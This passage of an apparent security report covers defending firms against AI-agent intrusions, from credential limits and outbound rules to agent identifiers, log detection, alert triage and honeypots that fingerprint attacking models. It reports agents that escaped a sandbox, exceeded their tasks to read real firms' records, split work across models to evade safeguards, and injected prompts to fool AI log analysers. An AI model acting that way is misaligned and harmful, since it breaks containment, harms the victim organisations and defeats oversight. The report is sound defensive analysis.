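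Before reconnecting a system, the firm also has to check whether someone has already got in, since a patch does not remove an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that Malbear Labs recommends treating any internet-facing copy of JBoss Application Server 6, which no longer receives fixes, as already compromised.

### Exposed services and logins

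Taking services off the internet hinders reconnaissance and entry. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into over 100. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched digital records for related systems. They found a control panel that was open to the internet, though it probably didn't need to be. After hours of trial and error, they reported running commands on its server.

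A firm has to keep its web shop open to customers, but it can separate public systems from valuable ones. SharkNinja, one of the victims of that campaign, said the hacker had reached only a standalone site with product support information. Firms may also depend on sites they don't run. Cummins, another victim, said it was investigating a possible attack on a site operated by an outside vendor.

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It helps stop attackers from using guessed or stolen passwords to enter a network or move through it. The evidence for it in these attacks is indirect. The FortiGate attacker got in through accounts that had only a password. The agents at one East Asian university failed to guess passwords and got in through a software flaw. A second factor would not have stopped these agents, because the flaw let them bypass the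 login.

Multi-factor login also doesn't protect the session that follows. After a successful login, the server usually gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and anyone who steals it may be able to take over the session. The operator in Zhuhai whom Unit 42 investigated searched data stolen from Citrix gateways for such cookies. Help Net Security reports that at the American teachers' union, agents running on Cairn exploited a flaw in account creation to produce valid sessions of their own. Programs that log in to other programs can't answer a phone prompt, so they normally rely on stored keys instead.

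### What a stolen credential opens

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, which makes old leaks useless. Zorz describes how the agent that attacked a Greek government body used the keys from 2022 to forge an administrator's token, a digital pass that a system accepts in place of a login. Expired keys would have forced the agent to look for another way in, as CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's agents do whenever a route failed.

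Expiry helps much less against a fast intrusion. The PaperCut agents were collecting credentials within a minute of the mass attack's first break-ins, and in the fastest case they gained domain administrator access in five minutes. An intruder that fast has plenty of time to use a credential that lasts an hour, and one who stays on the machine can steal the next credential too. The firm should therefore also limit what each credential can do.

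Limits on what an agent can reach matter even when nobody intends an attack. On 15 October 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported that AI developers' agents had gone beyond their tasks during research and testing and read business records at real Indian organisations. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece, lists exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions among the causes. None of the organisations had noticed until the developers told them.

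Network separation interrupts lateral movement by letting each machine connect only to the machines it needs. In Operation Snowball, the agent could enter several internal networks because a single compromised server was connected to all of them. Separation also fails if the same credential works on both sides. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* describes how OpenAI's agent collected cloud and cluster credentials and used them to move between Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

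The PaperCut agents became domain administrator in three ways, and each has a different defence. One way used flaws from 2021, and patching would have blocked it. In some organisations, PaperCut already had full control of the network, and running it on a separate server under an ordinary account would have protected them. The agents also took privileged credentials from the print server's memory. Administrators can make this harder by never logging in to such servers with their most powerful accounts.

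### Outbound connections

Most firms restrict inbound connections to their servers more strictly than outbound ones. A default-deny rule for outbound traffic lets a server contact only listed destinations, which interrupts command and control, the download of further tools and some data theft. The PaperCut agents made victims' servers download programs from the attacker's machine and used other software to keep a connection to that machine open. A print server has little reason to contact an unknown address, so the rule could have blocked both without affecting printing.

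Blocking destinations is also harder to get around than blocking individual programs. When a relay program was blocked, the Snowball agent wrote a replacement, which would have been useless if the server could not contact the agent's address.

When a firm limits an agent's outbound connections, the permitted destinations become the weak point. OpenAI had limited its agent's test environment to installing software packages through one intermediary server. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, the agent found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. It later stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face itself, and researchers retrieved 510 items from two of them. Allowing connections to a well-known site is therefore risky if anyone can upload files there. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices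 for AI Agents* (2026) includes outbound limits among the controls for agents that a firm runs itself.

### How agent identifiers work

The controls described so far apply to all traffic. A firm may also want to treat the agents of customers and suppliers differently from unknown ones, but most automated requests currently arrive without reliable information about who is responsible for them. An agent identifier is a verifiable credential that supplies this information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give the example of a hospital's agent that submits claims to an insurer.

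1. **Issue.** The hospital registers its agent with an identity provider. The provider issues a digitally signed token containing a unique identifier, the hospital's name, the model, the employee who authorised the agent and the actions it may take. In this case, the agent may only submit claims.
2. **Signing.** The agent presents the token when it contacts the insurer. In some schemes the operator also signs each request with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one.
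3. **Verification.** The insurer's server checks the signature and asks a registry, the official record of issued identifiers, whether this one is still valid. It then checks that the request is within the agent's permissions.
4. **Logging.** The insurer records everything the agent does under its identifier. When the agent starts requesting a patient's old records, which it has no permission to see, the insurer blocks it.
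5. **Revocation.** The insurer warns the hospital and other healthcare organisations. The hospital discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked its agent and shuts it down. The registry can then mark the identifier as revoked so that other sites reject it.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol from Cloudflare, lets operators sign their agents' web requests so that the receiving site can verify which operator is responsible. But the signature does not distinguish between an operator's agents. If one agent out of a thousand has been hijacked, the site may have to block all of them or work out from their behaviour which one it is.

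IAPS proposes that operators of critical infrastructure require identifiers from every outside agent, starting with finance and healthcare. These sectors are likely to use agents early, and they already have regulators who could impose the requirement. They are also large enough to push agent providers to issue identifiers. IAPS recommends legal mandates, subsidies or both, because it expects voluntary adoption to be slow.

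### Why hostile agents will not register

Attackers have a reason not to register their agents, because registration gives investigators a name to trace and defenders an identifier to block. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines also has no provider that could require registration. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect most agents of this kind to have no identifier.

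Identifiers are still useful because they let a firm recognise legitimate agents and restrict the rest. The pump maker's web shop, for instance, could sort its traffic like this:

| Traffic | What the firm can conclude | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid identifier, permitted request | A known operator is responsible | Allow and log |
| Valid identifier, request outside its permissions | The agent may be faulty or hijacked | Block the request and contact the operator |
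| Revoked or forged identifier | The agent has no valid authorisation | Block |
| Automated traffic without an identifier | Nobody has vouched for it | Public pages only, with a low limit on requests |
| Traffic that looks like a person using a browser | Very little | Ordinary login and limits |

The last row shows the largest gap. An agent that works through an ordinary browser can look like a human visitor, and the shop can't demand an agent identifier from its human customers. The restrictions in the fourth row also work only while many legitimate agents have identifiers, because otherwise the shop would mostly be restricting its own customers. IAPS doesn't expect every agent to have an identifier, but thinks a plurality must.

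Identifiers could help more with rogue agents, whose operators have less reason to hide. If the agents in the Indian cases had signed their requests, the victims could have identified the developers from their logs. But the agent that attacked Hugging Face worked from someone else's server after its escape, so its traffic probably wouldn't have carried OpenAI's identifier.

### Stolen identities, privacy and competing standards

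Attackers can steal agent identifiers, forge them if the scheme is weak, or change them often so that nobody can connect their actions. They already use other people's AI accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent built to run on strangers' models and stolen keys, which saves its operators money and hides who they are. If a hijacked system also signed its requests, the attack would appear to come from the system's owner.

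A fixed token is weak evidence of who is acting because anyone who steals it can present it, according to the US standards institute NIST, as cited by Eurasia Review. Signing each request is safer as long as the private key stays secret. Neither method detects a legitimate agent that prompt injection has turned against its owner, because the agent's identifier remains valid. The receiving site would have to detect the change in the agent's behaviour.

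Agent identifiers also reveal information about the agents' owners. A supplier could learn which model a customer uses, which employee authorised a purchase and which other companies are involved. Keeping these records for investigations may conflict with the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing who gave it, but they add complexity and few organisations use them yet.

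IAPS counts dozens of incompatible technical standards for agent identity with no clear leader, including Web Bot Auth, OIDC-A (the one in the hospital example) and MCP-I. A firm would have to support several of them or leave some identifiers unread. Most schemes are better at verifying who operates an agent than what software it is running. IAPS wants governments and large infrastructure operators to settle on a common standard before companies commit to their own. Until that happens, the pump maker would gain more from replacing old keys and closing exposed services than from checking agent identifiers.

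### Whether this is just ordinary security advice

Security staff have long recommended all of these controls except agent identifiers. The evidence mostly supports using the established controls against AI agents too. Sophos (2026) concluded that AI was shortening attacks but not creating new types, although it added that there was some, though limited, evidence of novel attacks and that this evidence could grow.

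Basic settings have also stopped agents. The agent in Zhuhai first tried Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies on the internet, one of them a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed either automatic login or a public workflow, and that copy had neither. The agent then tried n8n, where the login requirement stopped it. Unit 42 said the agent failed by a narrow margin. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Unit 42's Andy Piazza said that most of the AI attacks his team sees are not very successful. He was discussing research from July 2026, before most of the larger campaigns came to light.

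When a control blocks agents that have a wide choice of targets, they often move on, so one good control may be enough to protect a firm. Agents with a fixed target look for another way in. Help Net Security reports that the agents attacking the East Asian university kept trying for nearly a full day.

This persistence is now cheap. In the campaign Reuters reported, successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours of probing, and model use cost roughly $5,000 in total, or about $4 per site tried and $50 per site breached. A human intruder might not have spent a day on a forgotten control panel. A targeted firm gains more from finding forgotten systems like this than from adding another layer to a login that already works. It can start as the agents did, by searching public indexes of internet-connected machines for its own name and addresses.

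## Detecting AI agents from logs and network behaviour

Some intruders will get past a firm's patches and credential limits, and the firm then depends on its telemetry to notice them. Most steps of an intrusion leave a record, but it is hard to find the few hostile records among millions of ordinary ones in time to act.

### From a log entry to an alarm

Suppose an agent breaks into the pump maker's print server, reads a stored password and uses it to log in to the file server. The firm's host logs, which come from software on each machine, list the programs that start and the files they open. Network logs list the machines' connections to each other and to the internet. Identity logs record logins and account changes, and cloud logs record the commands that people and programs send to the firm's cloud account.

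No single log is enough to detect an AI agent. An intruder who takes over a program can also use its account, so the intruder's commands may look like the work of a legitimate service, as Elastic points out. If an agent takes over print software and logs in with a valid password, for example, the host log attributes its commands to the print software and the identity log records a successful login.

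A central system collects these records and normalises them, which means converting them to a common format. One product may label an address "source" and another "client". The clocks on two machines may also differ by several minutes, and if the system doesn't correct for this, it may put the events of a five-minute intrusion in the wrong order.

Some alerts come from rules, which are triggered by a fixed condition, such as print software starting a command shell. Others come from anomaly scores, which measure how far activity is from normal. A simple score is today's count minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. If an account opens 20 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 400 files scores (400 − 20)/5 = 76. With an alarm threshold of 4, the firm would catch that but miss an intruder who opened 35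 files and scored 3.

Correlation connects alerts that share a machine, an account or a time. A shell opening on a print server, a program reading a stored password and a new login can each have an innocent explanation, but few innocent events produce all three within two minutes. An agent can vary its commands, but it still has to get credentials and use them. Elastic recommends matching records of credential theft on a machine with records of someone using those credentials elsewhere, and advises firms to keep watching for the theft and use of credentials on machines where approved AI agents run.

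A language model may then summarise the connected alerts and rank them for an analyst, who decides whether this is an attack and what to disconnect. The firm can also let software end a session, disable an account or isolate a machine without an analyst's approval. Because an intrusion may take only five minutes, some of these responses have to be automatic. The best actions to automate are those that are easy to reverse, such as making an employee log in again, which takes a minute. Shutting down the web shop by mistake would lose the firm orders.

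### Eight minutes in a cloud account

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder found valid keys to a company's Amazon Web Services account in storage that anyone could read. With them, the intruder could view most of the company's cloud services and change the code of its Lambda functions, small programs that run on demand.

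One of these functions ran with administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code three times, first targeting a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator. The final version created new keys for an actual administrator. The sequence, including the search for administrators, took eight minutes.

The intruder then used 19 identities (14 sessions under six roles, plus five user accounts) and changed internet address with every request. One of the accounts was an administrator account that the intruder had created. If the company had disabled only the stolen keys, the intruder could have continued with the other identities. To contain such an intrusion, a firm therefore has to cut off every identity that the stolen keys led to, and it can only identify them by correlating activity.

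The intruder confirmed that the company wasn't logging its use of AI models, then called nine models at the company's expense. Brucato and Clark point out that calls to models nobody in a company uses are a warning sign in themselves. Sysdig's other rules for this attack detect changes to a function's code, new access keys, new administrator rights and rapid listing of accounts. These rules apply whether or not an AI is involved. However, a company that updates its software every day will change function code constantly, so the rules are most useful in combination.

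Brucato and Clark infer from several clues that the intruder used a language model. The intruder very quickly produced code with comments and thorough error handling. The intruder also tried account numbers from outside the organisation, including 123456789012 and the same digits in reverse, and named one session "claude-session". A later script tried to download training code from a nonexistent Anthropic page on GitHub.

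The invented page is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have run it. A person could also have typed the session name or left dummy account numbers in a template. The route to administrator rights was already public, so a skilled person with prepared code might have been just as fast.

### Traces that may indicate an agent

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think almost nothing is known about how agents behave inside networks. The grades in this table are therefore judgements based on individual cases rather than measured error rates.

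| Trace | Recorded example | Other explanations | Evidence that an agent is acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many parallel sessions | Eight at once on a gateway in Sysdig's May 2026 case | Scripts, backup software, the firm's own agents | Weak alone |
| Short gaps between varied commands | Over 1,500 commands an hour from Vapor Panda's agents | A script with prepared alternatives | Fairly strong if each command depends on the last result |
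| Rapid repair of failed commands | Function code replaced three times within eight minutes | A skilled person, automatic retries | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Activity without rest periods | Cairn operations of more than 50 hours | Shifts, scheduled jobs | Weak |
| Machine-written comments | Malware with comments that label its own filler code | People who use AI to write code | Strong for who wrote the code, weak for who ran it |
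| Invented account names or numbers | 123456789012 in the eight-minute intrusion | Placeholders, typing errors | Moderate, but rare |
| Calls to model services | LAMEHUG, malware used in Ukraine | Staff and approved software | Strong only where such calls are unusual |
| Prompts or access keys inside malware | 284 keys across LAMEHUG samples | Harmless programs also contain both | Strong once other evidence shows the file is malicious |

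Varied commands issued at high speed are the most useful behavioural sign of an AI agent, because scripts rarely adapt and people rarely work that fast. Attackers can hide this sign by adding delays, but the delays slow the attack and give the firm more time to respond.

The evidence on rest periods is poor. Long operations suggest automation, but Kaspersky noticed restarts during business hours, which suggests that an agent may still depend on people who go home at night.

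Code comments are better evidence, though mainly of how attackers write their tools. Google's threat researchers found comments in CANFAIL, malware from suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations, explaining that parts of its code do nothing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) also describes an exploit with a made-up severity score for the flaw it attacked. An attacker can delete such comments in seconds, and the pump maker's own programmers may produce similar ones.

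According to Elastic, responders to the Hugging Face attack noticed that the agent repeated actions that had already worked, perhaps because parallel copies didn't share their results, and followed skilled moves with malformed commands. Elastic recommends using these odd habits as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything.

### Malware that queries a model

In most of the recorded campaigns, the harness seems to have run on the attacker's servers and contacted the model from there, so the victim's logs contained no calls to a model. Such calls appear only when something inside the victim's network makes them, as the LAMEHUG malware did. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found LAMEHUG in emails to government bodies, hidden in an archive disguised as a ministry document, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. CERT-UA attributed the attack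 with moderate confidence to APT28, a group linked to the Russian state.

Once a victim opened the malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, it asked a Qwen model, hosted by Hugging Face, for Windows commands that would describe the computer and copy its documents. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL as the first malware that Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

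The commands could differ from one run to the next, so rules that look for exact text are less reliable. The firm can instead look for connections to the model service, Hugging Face. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on LAMEHUG describes this traffic as abnormal in most companies. At the pump maker, an unfamiliar program on an accountant's computer contacting Hugging Face would deserve immediate attention. The same connection from a programmer's computer might be harmless. Akamai has also found malware that hides its traffic among requests to model services.

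Malware can also use AI tools that are already on the victim's computer. A program Google calls QUIETVAULT steals developers' credentials and then has the victim's AI tools search for more. The calls to the AI model come from software the firm has approved, so the firm has to watch which files the tool opens and where those files are sent.

Malware that calls a hosted model usually has to carry prompts and an access key. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* counts 284 different Hugging Face keys across its LAMEHUG samples. The security company Cato Networks counted about 270 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers probably included so many so that the malware would keep working if Hugging Face cancelled some. The keys had leaked in 2023, so cancelling them promptly could have disabled the malware before anyone used it.

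PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Google's Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns places to tap or swipe. It is harder to disable because its operators can replace a blocked Gemini key or control server while the malware is running. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it could identify and found no infected apps in its store.

Searching malware for malicious prompts can also fail. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for code to download and run a file. Nothing in the request is clearly malicious on its own. HONESTCUE runs the code in memory and leaves no copy on disk to scan, though the download still creates a network connection. Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE.

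Wiz's 2025 *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that attackers gained little from these early designs. They could have generated and tested the commands beforehand and put them in the malware, which would have avoided both refusals by the model and records at its provider. This criticism fits LAMEHUG, whose tasks were simple and fixed, but applies less to PROMPTSPY, because a model that interprets the screen can deal with layouts the attacker never saw.

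### When the model runs on the attacker's own machines

An attacker who runs a model privately makes no calls to a commercial service and uses no stolen keys that could be cancelled. The victim sees commands arriving from a server and cannot tell from the connection whether a person, a script or a model chose them.

The firm's logs can still record the effects of those commands, because the agent has to log in, start programs, open files and move data. When an attacker runs the model privately, defenders therefore lose much of the evidence that an AI is involved, but they keep most of their evidence of an intrusion.

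An attacker could also run the model on the victim's machine. PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to be a university research project, used a local model, which Wiz notes would have avoided a provider's monitoring. Researchers could still find its prompts in the program. A capable model is also a large file that needs a lot of computing power, so a firm might notice one on an ordinary office computer.

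Some attackers falsely claim to have their own models. Sellers on criminal forums advertised a tool called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts behind it.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detection rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company has one million sessions a day, of which ten are hostile. Its login rule catches 95 per cent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces 9.5 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.94 per cent of its alarms are real.

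When attacks are this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more than catching the last few per cent of hostile sessions. Catching every hostile session would raise the share of alerts that are truly hostile to 0.99 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to almost 9 per cent.

The company can also check each alarm against different evidence, such as host logs. If that check keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, 8.55 real and ten false alarms remain each day, so about 46 per cent are real. But the company then misses 1.45 hostile sessions a day instead of 0.5.

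Multiplying odds gives the same result. A session starts with odds of about 1 to 100,000 of being hostile. The login rule is 950 times as likely to raise an alarm for a hostile session as for a harmless one (0.95/0.001), and the host check is 90 times as likely to confirm the alarm if the session is hostile (0.9/0.01). The resulting odds are 0.855 to 1, or 46 per cent. With another independent check as good as the host check, almost 99 per cent of alarms would be real, but the company would catch only about 7.7 of the ten hostile sessions.

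These gains depend on the checks being independent. A new backup program might log in to many machines and open many files, triggering both the login rule and the host check. If the host check keeps 20 per cent of the false alarms for this reason, instead of 1 per cent, only 4 per cent of the remaining alarms are real.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the login rule alone creates 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Adding the host check cuts this to about three hours. Software that automatically contained every session flagged by the login rule alone would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day.

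Security teams are already overloaded. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67 per cent unread. If the company in the example read a random third of its alerts, its effective detection rate would fall from 95 per cent to about 31 per cent.

The pump maker might have 10,000 sessions a day and no intruder for most of the year. The login rule would give it ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps one intrusion. Staff who have dismissed thousands of identical alarms may well dismiss the real one too. With the host check, a false alarm would occur about once every ten days, which is rare enough for a small team to take each alarm seriously.

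SentinelLABS also got mostly false positives when it searched for malware that uses language models. It first looked for access keys to AI models in a year of files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. More than 7,000 files contained a key, but almost all were harmless programs whose developers had left keys inside. The search worked better when the researchers looked for prompts and had a language model score how malicious each one seemed. They found a previously unknown program, MalTerminal, that could use GPT-4 to generate ransomware code, but no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

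### Letting a language model sort the alarms

A language model can serve as one of these checks by reading alerts from several products, looking up what an account normally does and explaining why an event seems suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which analysts with AI assistance were more accurate and finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster than those without it. In other research, experimental agents roughly halved the number of alerts that people had to review.

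Gains of this size would reduce the large company's problem but not solve it. If investigation times fell by 45 to 61 per cent, its 1,010 daily alarms would still keep eight to 12 people busy. Halving the alarms would leave about 500, most of them false. The independent host check in the example helped far more, but its accuracy was assumed, whereas the AI results were measured.

Independent tests in working security teams are rare, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. Elastic, which sells such tools, replayed the Hugging Face intrusion through its own product, and a language model combined the alerts into a single account of the attack. But the replay used mock data built from public reports of a known attack, so it doesn't show how well the product would handle an unknown attack among ordinary alerts. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted triage did help detect the original intrusion.

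The most dangerous error an AI tool can make when sorting alerts is to call a real attack harmless, because an analyst may never look at it again. A firm can't judge this risk from the number of alerts the tool removes, since a tool that halves the workload could also discard half of the real attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an AI system might reduce the number of alerts, which is easy to measure, at the expense of accurate detection. It may also invent facts, and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The firm should therefore mix simulated attacks into its ordinary alerts and count how many the tool closes as harmless.

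Attackers can also try to influence the model directly through the logs it reads, which contain file names, web addresses, commands and failed usernames that an intruder chooses. Prompt injection through such text could cause the model to treat an attack as an approved test. According to Google, a publicly available attack tool called FRUITSHELL contains prompts meant to get it past AI security systems, and attackers have used it in real operations. Google gives no figure for how often the prompts work. The security company Check Point predicts in The Hacker News that there will be hundreds of attempts to evade AI analysis, as happened with earlier security tools.

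Models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they analyse, so telling the model to ignore instructions in the logs is not a dependable defence. Limiting the damage a deceived model can do is safer. The pump maker could let the model raise an alert's priority but not close alerts about administrator accounts or stolen credentials. A fixed rule could send those alerts to a person whatever the model concludes. For some decisions, the model needs only counts and event types, which give an attacker far less room to insert instructions.

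A firm can decide how much to delegate to a model based on the model's record. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a simulated exercise in which analysts at first reviewed everything an AI assistant produced, and every critical action needed their approval. They let the assistant make routine decisions alone only after it had proved reliable.

The pump maker should be more cautious about alarms from customers' plants. In industrial systems, the same alarm may come from an attack, a broken part or normal variation in the process, and few plants have staff who understand both the network and the machinery. A model could help interpret such an alarm, but a wrong automatic response could stop a working pump.

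### Why agents may become harder to detect

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be harder to detect than conventional attackers because they can vary their behaviour, spread their activity across several AI providers and attack many targets at once.

Detection rules that rely on repeated patterns are less reliable when behaviour varies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour. This example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google found that PROMPTFLUX was still in development, with unfinished features switched off, and could not yet compromise a device or network.

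A patient agent could evade anomaly scoring by keeping its activity just below the alarm threshold, like the intruder who opened 35 files, and by using the same administration tools as the firm's own agents. As firms run more agents of their own, behavioural traces such as parallel sessions and rapid commands will become normal and therefore somewhat less useful for detection. Elastic's advice to watch for credential theft and its consequences should remain more useful.

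Splitting work across providers already helps attackers evade safeguards. In one study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced malicious code in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for either model alone. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

This is a bigger problem for AI providers than for the targeted firm, because the attacker's commands all have to act on the firm's systems, wherever they come from. The firm may be the only party able to see the whole attack, provided it collects logs from its offices, cloud account and suppliers' connections in one place. If a different team watches each source, each will see only part of the attack.

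Simultaneous campaigns strain people more than software. Security teams usually leave common attacks to automatic tools and focus on the few sophisticated ones. That division stops working if agents make carefully adapted attacks as common as spam. A mid-sized firm that relies on an outside security company also faces the risk that an attack like the PaperCut campaign could hit dozens of that company's customers in the same hour. The pump maker should ask how quickly it would get help if that happened.

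### Detecting an intrusion and proving that an AI ran it

The first open question about detection that Mittelsteadt and colleagues list is how to tell agents' activity from people's. Governments need the answer because they have almost no data on how often agents attack. A firm in the middle of an intrusion needs it much less. In the eight-minute case, the company had good reason to act as soon as an unexpected administrator key appeared, whether a person or an agent had created it.

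Evidence that an intruder is an AI is often ambiguous even after weeks of analysis, as the clues were in Sysdig's case. A firm that waited for proof would lose the time in which containment still helps. If it acted only on proof of an AI, it would also leave human intruders alone and might disconnect its own agents.

Suspecting that an agent is involved can still improve a firm's response. The firm should expect the intruder to hold several credentials already and to try another route within seconds of losing one. It should therefore disable all the linked accounts and connections at the same time.

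## Decoy systems and tests that identify the model behind an attack

Detection rules for production systems have to separate intruders from the employees who use the same machines. A honeypot, which is a decoy with no legitimate users, avoids most of that problem. Nobody at the pump maker has a reason to log in to a decoy server, so one login attempt there deserves more attention than thousands on the real file server. Some decoys can also help a firm tell whether an intruder is an AI agent, and sometimes which model it runs on.

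### How a decoy raises an alarm

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of research on honeypots and language models, that decoys spare defenders the tedious search for hostile activity among harmless records. A decoy also works without a prior description of the attack. On 17 October 2026, MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws. According to Amazon's Moses, this was four days before the flaws became public, when few firms could have had a detection rule for them.

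A decoy can be a whole server or a single line in a file.

| Decoy | What triggers the alarm | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Server on the internal network | Any connection | The firm's own security scans |
| File with a tempting name | Someone opens or copies it | Curious staff, backup programs |
| Administrator account without an owner | Any login attempt | Staff tidying up old accounts |
| Cloud key without permissions | Any use of the key | A programmer who finds it and tries it |
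| Record of a customer who doesn't exist | A query that returns the record | Reports that export every customer |

Decoy credentials are especially useful because they can trigger an alarm even if no one notices the theft. If an agent copies a fake password from a print server's memory, the server may record nothing unusual. Trying the password triggers the alarm, and the login system can report which machine the attempt came from.

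A decoy's location matters as much as its type. Decoys on the public internet, like any server there, receive hostile traffic all day. One public honeypot run by the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded 156,368 attempts from a single address, and MadPot records almost two billion interactions a day. Researchers can learn from this traffic, but there is too much of it to serve as an alarm. A decoy inside the network can serve as one because it gets little traffic until someone has got past the outer defences.

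More realistic decoys carry more risk. A simple decoy that imitates little more than a login page is cheap and safe but unconvincing. An elaborate one is a real machine that an intruder could take over and use to attack others, so the firm has to keep real credentials off it and prevent it from connecting to anything valuable.

### Testing whether the intruder is a language model

A decoy can display text that a script would ignore but a model might act on, such as a request to run a harmless command. This is prompt injection used for defence. A person could also follow the request, so the defender measures how long the reply takes. A script can't follow a request its author didn't foresee, and a person needs time to read and type, so a sensible reply within a second or two suggests a language model.

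Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research introduced this test in 2024. They added injected text and timing checks to an ordinary honeypot for SSH, a protocol for logging in to machines remotely. In about three months they counted about 8.1 million attack attempts and eight suspected AI agents, or roughly one in a million. The figure is old and could be too high or too low, because some of the eight may not have been agents and agents that ignored the text would not have been counted.

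The results page for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists about 16 per cent of attempts as coming from China and 13 per cent from the United States. These are the locations of the connecting machines, which attackers may have rented or broken into.

Newer models are better at recognising injected instructions. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had agents running on five models attack a decoy containing a published prompt injection that asked for the model's name. The agents replied in 27 of 30 runs but never gave their own model's name. The replies still showed that something had read and acted on the text, so the injection worked as a test for a language model, but it also exposed the decoy. In the 21 runs that the researchers could judge fairly, every agent recognised the injection, and in 12 the agent then called the server a trap. The agents kept attacking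 but told their operator what they had found.

A decoy can also test for a language model without injecting any instructions. Amazon Web Services presented a study on 3 December 2026 in which a decoy posed as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that an intruder read the list of tools, which had no public documentation, and within 348 milliseconds found the one that issued fake cloud credentials. It tried the credentials within ten seconds and then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

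Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) gives Amazon's reasoning. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A script could have matched the speed but could not have used tools its author had never seen. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and the longest pauses, 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. The intruder's use of the tools is stronger evidence than speed alone, because the defender had invented them and so no attacker could have prepared for them.

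### Identifying the model and the harness

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that are also meant to identify the attacking model. They named the method after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed where they came from. Each decoy offers something an attacker would want, such as keys for installing software on other machines. To get it, the agent has to complete steps that look like routine office work.

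In one step, the decoy requires the agent to name its model, supposedly to open a session. Agents often give another model's name. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models in the study gave the name of a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. The decoy therefore rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, and the agent tries again. The first name to pass this check was correct in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent for the first name the agent gave.

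In another step, the agent has to write something, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. Models have different writing habits, which the researchers measure by counting sequences of two to five characters and giving more weight to unusual ones. This turns the text from an attack into a list of numbers, f. The researchers also have a list of the same kind, Tₘ, for each known model m, and the average list across all recorded attacks, μ. They choose the model for which f − μ and Tₘ − μ point in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

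The text alone was enough to identify the right model in 36 to 54 per cent of runs, depending on the decoy and the test, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Combining the text with the name the model gave for itself raised accuracy to 90 to 92 per cent. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers tested on a harness or a type of attack left out of the training data. Most of that robustness comes from using the names the models give, which requires no training data.

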